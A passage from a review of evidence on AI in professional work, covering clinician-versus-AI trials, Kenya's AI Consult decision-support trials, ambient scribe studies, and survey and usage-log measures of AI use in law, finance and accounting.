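Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but offering it reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. The changes occurred mostly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input. Nobody graded the decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether care improved. A written-case trial would probably miss an effect like this, because graders mark each case separately and may accept either a cautious or a more active plan.

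### Why a doctor with AI can do worse than AI alone

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The last figure for AI alone is calculated from Chanda and colleagues' counts, which imply that the assistant was right in 644 of 736 decisions. In the management trial and Everett's trial, the gap between doctors with AI and AI alone could have been due to chance.

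An updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. In the added trial, 101 American generalists wrote plans for cases that other doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Access to GPT-5.4 raised their scores, but they still did worse than the leading models working alone.

Poor prompting probably explains part of Goh and colleagues' result, as they suggested themselves. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the doctors had to write their own. When Everett and colleagues removed the need for doctors to write prompts, the gap between doctors using AI and AI alone shrank to between 2 and 5 points. But Wu and colleagues found that the number of messages a doctor sent did not predict the score. In Goh's first trial, doctors who used AI at least monthly gained 5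 points and the others gained nothing, but with so few doctors the difference could be due to chance.

Marking schemes reward completeness, which favours the long, complete answers that language models write. In the management trial, every extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, and adjusting for length cut the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. That adjustment may remove too much, since a doctor who thinks of more options because of the AI will also write more. In Goh's first trial, the list of diagnoses and the evidence for and against them accounted for 15 of the 19 marks, so a doctor who went straight to the right diagnosis and wrote little could score badly.

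The marking scheme is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Everett and colleagues counted only the AI's first three diagnoses and first three next steps, and it still scored 87%. Wu and colleagues penalised harmful recommendations as well as omissions, which should discourage padding. Doctors may still lose marks for not writing down routine steps they would take in practice.

The trials with planted errors show that doctors sometimes follow bad advice from an AI, even after training. They also follow its ordinary errors. When the doctors in Everett's study revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%. But a good model gives bad advice fairly rarely, which limits how much of the gap over-reliance can explain.

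**Ignoring good advice.** The evidence is strongest for under-reliance. In 171 decisions in Chanda's study, the doctor was initially wrong and the assistant was right, and in 61 of those the doctor's final answer was still wrong. Doctors gave up a right answer after wrong advice only 17 times, so not taking good advice led to more than three times as many wrong answers as following bad advice. Wu and colleagues found that doctors often left out valuable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them.

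In a randomised study described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays also gave too little weight to an AI's output. Using the AI brought no average gain, although it outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that doctors should step aside once AI is consistently better than they are at a task, because having a doctor correct it tends to make the results worse. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people who were better than the AI gained from working with it, while people who were worse lowered its performance. One co-author, Vinod Khosla, has invested in OpenAI, and another runs a health AI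 company.

The essay concedes that most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases, so testing its argument properly requires trials in working clinics, such as one in Kenya.

Wu and colleagues' results point the other way. They calculate that the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and the AI if doctors had included the valuable recommendations they left out, because each side had thought of things the other missed. This is a best case, since it seems to add only advice that specialists had judged appropriate, and in practice a doctor has to identify that advice without the specialists' judgments.

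Another option is to divide the cases. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the radiology study, proposes that AI read the scans it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing AI advice only when they are unsure. This requires the model's confidence to be a good guide to its accuracy, but Wu and colleagues warn that current models cannot reliably indicate when their answers are uncertain.

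## Trials of AI in clinics with real patients

Trials in working clinics can follow patients after the visit and show whether clinicians keep using a tool when they are busy. In the written-case experiments, the doctors' answers did not affect any patient's care. Most of the evidence from clinic trials is about clinical decision support and ambient scribes.

### Decision support in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a year of supervised practice, treat most of the patients and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic record to catch their mistakes.

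When an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns one of three signals within seconds. Green means the model found no problem. Yellow is a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but may still reject. The officer therefore always decides before seeing the AI's response, as in one arm of the trial by Everett and colleagues.

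Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult in a cluster-randomised trial between April and July 2025. They randomly gave 52 officers the tool and left 51 with the ordinary record.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group each patient's officer was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered coming back with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event, also without knowing the group.

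Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference was statistically significant.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted figures favour AI. This can happen when the two groups contain different mixes of patients, and the trial's groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the AI group is larger, this raises the AI group's overall failure rate, even if the tool helps at every clinic.

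An invented example with two clinics shows the arithmetic:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic avoids this by comparing patients within the same clinic. Agweyu and colleagues' model also allows for some officers having more failures than others, whichever group they are in.

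The estimates for individual clinics fit this explanation, since they favoured AI at 14 of the 16. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all 16.

The adjusted figure is the better guide to the tool's effect, but it is based on only 196 failures. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. An effect that large is unlikely because it lies just outside the confidence interval, but a reduction of about a fifth is still quite possible. Under the trial's own assumptions about clustering, confirming an odds ratio of 0.77 would take roughly 40,000 patients, more than four times as many as it enrolled.

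Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group. The panel attributed none to the tool. Detecting a modest effect on such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

Two weeks may also be too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound through the stethoscope while examining an infant. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping to catch a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and says the child would otherwise have gone home. A child sent home with that defect might well seem no worse on day 14 and so not count as a treatment failure.

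### Better notes and ignored warnings

AI Consult improved the records. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 70% higher with the AI.

It is less clear that the care itself improved. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group received antibiotics, and the trial found no significant difference in whether antibiotics were used correctly. New diagnoses of high blood pressure and treatment for it were no more common with AI. Officers could also copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from the model's wording.

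The tool cost about $0.04 per patient in model fees, which would be roughly $16,000 a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits. This excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower in the AI group, more than the model fees, but Agweyu and colleagues found this in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

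The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision about the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

These officers seem to have undervalued good advice, as doctors did in the written-case experiments, though they also had practical reasons not to follow it. The earlier study at the same clinics found that some officers wrote up a visit only after the patient had gone to collect their medicine, so acting on a red alert would have meant calling the patient back and changing the plan. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the advice because they wanted to measure the tool's effect in ordinary use. The trial therefore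 cannot show what would happen if officers followed the advice more often.

### The earlier study at the same clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) had reported a much more encouraging result from 15 of Penda's clinics. Although Penda introduced the tool as a quality improvement project, it split the officers within each clinic in a way equivalent to random assignment. The study differed from the later trial mainly in what the researchers measured and how hard Penda pushed its officers to use the tool.

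| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 officers | 9,691 patients, 103 officers |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, personal scores and recognition | No added incentives |
| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in a sample of the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
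| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |
| Result for patients | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without (not significant) | 2.2% treatment failure with AI, 2.0% without |
| Funding | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | Gates Foundation |

Both studies found better notes but no significant benefit to patients. Korom and colleagues emphasized the notes, while the later trial measured a patient outcome chosen in advance. Korom and Kiptinness also co-authored the later trial, and both hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

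Most of the errors probably did not affect how patients felt two weeks later, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better, often whatever the clinician does. The figures in the earlier study imply that doctors found a meaningful treatment error in about 57% of the control group's visits. In the later trial, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. The two measures come from different samples, but the gap is so wide that errors could fall by 13% without a visible fall in failures.

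The coaching also mattered. Korom and colleagues found that in the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved nearly as often as the control group would have, in 35% to 40% of visits. The software ran silently for the control group, so the researchers could count the alerts those officers would have seen. Penda then appointed a colleague at each clinic to promote the tool and showed the officers with AI how their scores compared with their peers'. The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group in the first month, which is compatible with no effect, and 13% lower afterwards.

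A third possible reason is that some control officers had already learned from the tool. The trial began at the same company four days after the earlier study ended. During the earlier study, the share of the AI group's visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers were learning to avoid common mistakes. If some of them joined the trial's control group, they would have kept those habits, narrowing the difference between the groups. Agweyu and colleagues do not estimate this effect, though they say that officers at the same clinic may have shared ideas and that Penda's existing quality checks left less room for improvement.

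Two doctors rating the same visit had only fair agreement on whether it contained an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one. A more serious possibility is that the raters, who saw only the documentation, took a fuller note as a sign of better care.

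### An emergency department where doctors stopped opening the tool

AI Consult runs automatically, but doctors are less likely to use a tool they must open themselves. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a paper in *Nature Medicine*, describes a four-week pilot of one such tool in a large emergency department. The tool, SHAKED, combines several language models. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*.

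The pilot covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the system and one without. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations with specialists took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with AI, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. It also fell within each shift, as the odds that a doctor would open the system dropped by 28% with every extra hour on duty. At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of using it at one point in a shift would have about a 36% chance four hours later. Doctors were most likely to use it for radiology consultations, where the odds were about three times as high.

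Yesil attributes the declines in use to fatigue and the extra work of another interface. Fatigue explains the decline within shifts better than the decline over weeks, since doctors were presumably no more tired in the fourth week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the system helped with and stopped opening it for the rest. Emergency doctors also often spend the end of a shift finishing existing cases and handing them over, which leaves fewer new decisions to ask the system about.

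The developers have described much larger gains. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports their claim that a system named Shaked, apparently the same one, has cut the time needed to admit patients at Rambam hospital in Haifa by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. The claim covers about six months of use in both the adult and the children's departments, so the larger gains may reflect a later version or wider adoption. They may also reflect other changes at the hospital, because the report mentions no comparison group. The pilot's smaller figures are more credible because it had one.

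Penda had a similar experience with the first version of AI Consult. Officers had to click a button to use it, and they did so in only about 60% of visits, so the second version checks every visit automatically. But officers start to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often, and Penda had to loosen its thresholds after early versions sent too many red alerts about details missing from patients' histories.

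### Randomised trials of ambient scribes

An ambient scribe has an easier task than decision support. It takes over writing notes, which most doctors dislike, and the doctor does not have to accept its assessment of a patient.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. For two months from November 2024, a third were given Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third were given a rival product, Nabla, and a third worked as usual. The trial covered 72,000 patient visits, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, where Paul Lukac is listed as lead author.

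*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a second trial, at the University of Wisconsin. The university's hospital and the US National Institutes of Health funded it, and the scribe's vendor contributed nothing. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but start times are random, so those still waiting serve as the comparison group. It included 66 clinicians in three six-week waves over 24 weeks, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*. The results come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

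| | Nabla at UCLA | DAX at UCLA | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on notes, compared with no scribe | 9.5% less (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) | 1.7% less (not significant) | 0.36 hours a day less, or about 22 minutes |
| Burnout and stress | 2.7 points better on a scale from 10 to 50 | 2.8 points better on the same scale | Less exhaustion and detachment, no significant gain in professional fulfilment |
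| Errors | Significant inaccuracies "occasionally" | Significant inaccuracies "occasionally" | No loss of note quality |

At UCLA, doctors used DAX in only 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, and the trial averaged the effect over all visits. If Nabla's whole 9.5% saving came from the visits where doctors used it, they spent about a third less time on those notes (9.5 ÷ 29.5). Using it at every visit might not save a third overall, because doctors probably chose the visits where they expected it to help.

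The two products improved burnout scores by almost the same amount, although only Nabla saved a measurable amount of time. The improvement may come from something other than time saved, such as not having to type while a patient is talking or remember details until the evening. It could also partly be a response to getting a new tool. Doctors knew which group they were in and rated their own stress, and the UCLA trial's paper says the burnout results need confirmation in larger trials.

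A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, describes a third randomised trial, in which clinicians tried two AI scribes in turn. The trial also found that clinicians spent less time on notes and had less burnout.

### Larger studies without randomisation

Rotenstein and colleagues published the largest controlled comparison in *JAMA* in 2026, and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises it. The study followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems and used difference-in-differences to compare the 1,809 who adopted an AI scribe with those who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer in the electronic record as a whole.

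Clinicians at four of the five institutions chose whether to take part, so adopters and their colleagues may already have been on different trends. For example, if doctors signed up just after an unusually heavy period of paperwork, their note time would have fallen even without a scribe.

As at UCLA, many adopters used the scribe for only some of their notes. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that 780 adopters used it for less than half of their notes and 577 for half or more, but gives no figure for the other 452. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* lists foundation, philanthropic and federal funding for the study and discloses that Rotenstein sits on an AI advisory board for Augmedix, a medical documentation company.

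Adopters also saw slightly more patients, about half a visit more per week. A doctor with five eight-hour days of appointments would spend about 67 fewer minutes a week in patient records, a saving of around 2% of the average working week that American doctors report. Half a visit takes only a small part of that time. The rest could have gone to longer conversations, other paperwork or an earlier trip home. Clinics also book appointments weeks ahead, so a few spare minutes at the end of each day don't become an extra appointment unless someone changes the schedule.

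The effect on billing is less certain. The Wisconsin trial found that diagnosis codes on bills were more accurate with AI notes. In the United States these codes can affect what an insurer pays, so a fuller note may bring a clinic more money for the same visit. The extra money would help the clinic pay for the scribe, but it would be a cost to insurers rather than a gain in productivity.

Studies without a comparison group report the largest falls in burnout:

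- *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems. The share with burnout in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days.
- Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) describes surveys of more than 1,400 clinicians at two health systems. At one of them, Mass General Brigham, burnout was 21.2 percentage points lower after 84 days.

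Early users of AI scribes are likely to be clinicians who expect to like them, and those who dislike them may stop answering surveys. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the randomised trials found effects in the same direction, but studies with these weaknesses are likely to exaggerate it.

Doctors also tend to overestimate the time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The record system's logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, counting only the 45 of 79 participants who used the scribe heavily. Burnout did not change significantly.

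Simulations have found even larger savings. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* staged primary care visits and found that a scribe cut documentation from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, a fall of 69%, but the visits were not significantly shorter. Trials in real clinics at UCLA found savings of 10% or less, averaged over all visits. The difference is partly because the scribe is used in every simulated visit, and probably partly because real notes must also satisfy insurers and the next doctor to see the patient.

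### Errors in the notes

An AI scribe interprets a conversation as well as transcribing it, so it can leave out a symptom, attribute a relative's remark to the patient or add something that nobody said. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each with one AI note and one clinician's note for the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40) because they were more thorough and better organised. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5). With so few pairs, the difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but it matches the legal trials, where AI improved clarity and organisation more than accuracy.

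*Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives examples of AI scribe errors from a Dutch-speaking heart clinic. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg* (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. These errors are absurd enough to spot easily. A more dangerous one was the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which appeared after a patient had described their cancer treatment. It reads like something a doctor might write, and a cardiologist who signed it would have given advice outside their field.

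The doctor who signs the note is responsible for all of it, so time spent checking the draft limits the time saved. A doctor who saves a lot of time may be checking less. None of these studies measured both the time spent checking and the errors left in the signed notes, so they can't show whether the time saved came from less careful checking.

### AI that interviews patients

In all of these trials, a clinician still held the conversation with the patient. Having AI take the patient's history could free time in the visit, which AI barely did in the scribe trials. It would also test whether AI can ask the right questions, which written cases do not test.

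The evidence here is thin. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* reports a feasibility study of 32 adults who walked into an emergency department in early 2024. After a first assessment by the medical team, patients gave their history to ChatGPT-4 while they waited for test results. The researchers compared the model with the emergency doctors on taking the history, suggesting diagnoses, recommending tests and deciding where the patient should go next. The medical team provided the usual care throughout, so the study could not show what happens when a clinic relies on the AI's interview. With only 32 patients, it would also probably miss a dangerous error that occurred once in a hundred interviews.

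In 2026, randomised trials tested one chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist and another that its developers designed with a local community for use in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues cite both alongside their own trial as emerging evidence from other settings. A field experiment at a Chinese hospital by Chen and colleagues found fewer prescriptions and more tests when patients could use a chatbot, but it did not measure patients' health. Utah is going further by piloting AI prescribing, which raises questions of licensing as well as safety.

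A safe trial of AI interviews would probably have to start as Penda did, with a clinician present and the AI's questions supplementing the clinician's own. The harder test is whether a clinician who reads the AI's summary can skip some questions without missing anything. If clinicians ask everything again, the interview may improve the record without saving any time.

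## Records and surveys of everyday professional use

Trials cover a few tools in places that agreed to take part. Researchers study how professionals use AI outside trials through surveys of workers, usage logs from AI companies, and firms' own records. In these data, AI is common in legal and financial offices and much rarer in decisions about patients. The time it saves is small when averaged over a whole profession.

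### Which tasks professionals use it for

The best national figures for the United States come from a quarterly survey by Bick and colleagues. They show workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ask which ones they do and which ones AI regularly helps them with. In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

The share of people in legal occupations (paralegals as well as lawyers) who use generative AI for work rose from 17% in the summer of 2024 to 67% in late 2025, then fell to 53% in the spring of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The fall is probably noise. Only about 1% of American workers have a legal occupation, so each quarterly survey probably reaches about forty of them, which gives a margin of error of around 15 percentage points. The average of the last four quarters, 61%, is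 a safer figure.

Answers about individual tasks are more informative than counts of users, because a lawyer who uses ChatGPT only to word a job advert still counts as a user. The table compares these answers with the use that Bick and colleagues would expect from ζ, the exposure score that assumes all the necessary software exists. The figures pool four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026.

| Task | Share of people doing the task who use AI for it | Share expected from exposure |
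|---|---|---|
| Researching laws and precedents | 50.1% | 27.8% |
| Preparing medical documents | 14.6% | 27.8% |
| Ordering medical tests or procedures | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Prescribing treatments or devices | 4.9% | 25.5% |
| Evaluating patients' or clients' conditions | 4.2% | 17.9% |

Legal research gets nearly twice the expected use of generative AI, while prescribing gets about a fifth of the expected use. Bick and colleagues suggest that regulation, privacy and liability hold back its use for the medical tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* also gives privacy rules and cautious organisations as possible reasons for slow adoption in healthcare. The survey misses AI that people don't notice, such as an automatic check inside a patient record, so the medical figures are probably somewhat low. But unnoticed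 use would have to be very common to close gaps this wide.

Bick and colleagues find that the task explains only about 11% of the variation in who uses AI for what. Accounting for differences between individuals as well raises this to 44%, so two people doing the same work often differ because one uses AI for most things and the other hardly at all. People who were already using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per job. Some of that difference probably comes from keen people starting early. But if experience with one task does spread to others, professional use could grow for some time even if the tools don't improve.

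### Matching a conversation to a task

AI companies have far more data than any survey, but their logs usually record what users typed, not their occupations. Software therefore has to infer the task from the text.

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) describes how OpenAI classifies work messages by activity. A model reads a message along with up to nine earlier ones from the same conversation. It picks one of O*NET's broad activities, then a more detailed activity listed under that one or under the five most similar broad activities. Anthropic classifies whole conversations instead.

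Bick and colleagues point out that classifying chats by O*NET task is a problem because the tasks combine an activity with a purpose. If a lawyer pastes in a paragraph of a court filing and asks for a shorter version, the classifier may label the request as editing, although the lawyer is drafting a legal document. In OpenAI's data, 15.1% of chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose task list includes that item.

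Even perfect matching would not show how many lawyers use AI. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as

*C* = *ω* × *a* × *n*

where *ω* is the task's share of all work, *a* is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and *n* is the number of chats that one instance of the task takes. Suppose legal research and client emails are equally common, and half of lawyers use AI for each. If a research question takes ten messages and an email takes two, research will look five times as popular in a log that counts messages. Across 332 activities, the survey's distribution of AI use has a correlation of only 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.34 with Anthropic's. The two companies' logs correlate at 0.38 with each other.

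Chin and Richmond avoid part of the problem because they know their users' occupations. They took more than 800,000 work messages from Americans in eight occupation groups, including legal and finance but not medicine, and sorted them into three categories:

- 61.5% were generic, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings.
- 21.8% concerned tasks from the user's own occupation.
- 16.8% concerned tasks from another occupation.

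Among legal workers, 56% of non-generic messages were about another occupation's tasks. If their share of generic messages was close to the average, only about one in six of their work messages was distinctively legal. That may understate how much legal work they do with AI, since an email classed as generic may be to the other side's lawyer.

People outside a profession also do its tasks. In its June report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) found that on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, the share of conversations about tax was eight times as high as on an average day in May. It stayed high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. Accountants start preparing returns months earlier, so the sudden spike suggests that many users were taxpayers finishing their own returns. A classifier that uses only the text could count these conversations as evidence of AI use in accounting.

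Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) mapped 15 million interactions with Google's AI products to more than 800 occupations and 4,000 tasks. According to TechInformed, Gemini activity appeared in 68% of the occupations in the employment analysis, and the median occupation with any use passed Google's threshold for 21% of its tasks. Axios' *Google* (2026) describes this as the average worker using AI for 21% of tasks. That is a stronger claim, because a task passes the threshold when enough people somewhere ask about it, even though the typical worker may never do so.

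Also, 21% of tasks is not the same as 21% of working time. For example, *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that massage therapists spend 16% of their hours on the 44% of their tasks that are exposed to AI by the method of Eloundou and colleagues.

### Telling automation from augmentation

Anthropic classifies use as automation or augmentation by the pattern of the conversation, so even a request to make an email more casual counts as automation.

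Anthropic classified just over half of conversations on Claude's website as augmentation in its January 2026 report. In September 2025, it classified 77% of use by businesses that build Claude into their own software as automated, compared with about 50% of use on the website. Axios reports that less than 10% of interactions with Google's products seemed aimed at automating non-routine cognitive work.

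The classifier covers only the chat, so it misses any work done afterwards. A lawyer might ask for a whole contract in one message and then spend three hours rewriting it. The classifier would label this automation, although the lawyer did much of the task. The Decoder reports that Anthropic acknowledged this limitation in an early study. The classifier could also make the opposite error when a long exchange ends with the user accepting every word the model wrote.

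The measured share of automation also depends on the product. Anthropic found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while a typical session with Claude Code, its programming agent, took one prompt. As professionals move from chatbots to agents, the measured share will probably rise, even if they check the results just as carefully.

### Whose account, and whose work

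Claims about professional AI use often do not distinguish between individuals using AI, their firm having bought it, and AI contributing to client work.

Company logs are best at showing individual use, much of which is unrelated to work. About 35% of weekday Claude conversations are personal. The messages Chin and Richmond studied came from the individual ChatGPT accounts of people who had stated their occupation through a Business account they also held. The study excluded customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, a separate product, and messages about healthcare tasks. Like observed exposure, these logs also leave out specialised tools such as legal research platforms and ambient scribes.

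A firm's purchase of AI software is weak evidence that its staff use it. LawFuel's *Law Firms Are Rolling Out AI Faster Than They Can Measure Changes* (2026) reprints a press release from BARBRI, whose research found that nearly every firm had made progress in rolling out AI tools, but that training and the measurement of returns had not kept pace. BARBRI sells legal training and so has an interest in that conclusion, though the finding is consistent with the low confidence that legal teams reported in Factor's survey.

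Results can also vary widely with the definition of a user. According to Gallup figures in eWeek's *Which Jobs Are Using AI the Most?*, 57% of workers in professional services and 58% in finance used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only about a third in each used it a few times a week. In healthcare, 37% used it at least a few times a year, but that figure includes receptionists and cleaners as well as clinicians.

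The task-level survey comes closest to measuring use on client work. About half of the people who do legal research use AI for it, and most legal research is presumably for a client. The survey does not show whether these users relied on AI's answers or only used them as a starting point.

### Accountants and the month-end close

Firms' working records can show what changes when professionals use AI. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) planned to measure reporting quality, the number of clients, how accountants use their working hours, and their satisfaction and retention. According to CFO Brew (2025), the data include hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized companies and a survey of 277 accountants. The accounting software mainly classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts.

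Four results stand out:

- **Clients.** Accountants using AI handled 55% more clients a week.
- **Time.** They moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality.
- **Speed.** They closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner.
- **Detail.** Their ledgers were 12% more detailed.

The first result is a 55% rise in weekly client support. CFO Brew notes that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly, so the result does not mean that the accountants took on 55% more business. For example, an accountant with 20 clients who goes from working on ten of them in an average week to working on 15 or 16 increases weekly client support by about 55% without gaining any new clients. Clients may well be better served, but fee income need not rise.

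In a 40-hour week, 8.5% is about 3.4 hours. The accountants spent those hours on other work, so the firm's labour costs would not fall unless it changed its staffing.

According to MIT Sloan, firms using AI finished their monthly statements just over two weeks after the month's end, 7.5 calendar days sooner than other firms. That is a large change for clients, but the days can't be converted into working hours saved, because closing the books can take days while someone waits for an invoice.

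Ledger detail is the number of accounts a firm uses to sort its transactions. A firm that splits its travel account into one for flights and one for hotels has a more detailed ledger and can see more clearly where its money goes. If the software records hotel bills under flights, the ledger is still as detailed, but it is inaccurate.

The harder problem is that the accountants and firms using AI chose to do so. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) quotes the paper's cautious wording that AI adoption is "linked to" more detailed ledgers and "correlates with" closing the books faster. Firms that adopt new software early may already have tidier records, more organised managers or clients who send their receipts on time, and any of these would speed up closing the books without AI.

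In their research plan, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie proposed using the software's staggered introduction to compare firms that have it with firms still waiting, much as in the Wisconsin scribe trial. This solves the problem only if the order of introduction is unrelated to how well the firms already keep their books. Chance decided the order in the Wisconsin trial, but a software company might well start with the firms that are easiest to connect. I would treat the 7.5 days as an upper estimate of the software's effect until a study assigns the software at random.

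In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) follow the same employees over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as skill. Output per person rose as employees adopted new AI tools, and the company processed more contracts. However, employees may have adopted the tools just as their workloads grew, and Anthropic's staff are not typical office workers.

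### Hours expected, remembered and counted

The most quoted figures on time saved in law are forecasts. LawFuel's *AI’s ‘50% Shock’* cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report in which lawyers using generative AI expected it to free up about 240 hours a year. That is about five hours a week, or 12% of a 2,000-hour working year. Thomson Reuters sells AI research tools to lawyers.

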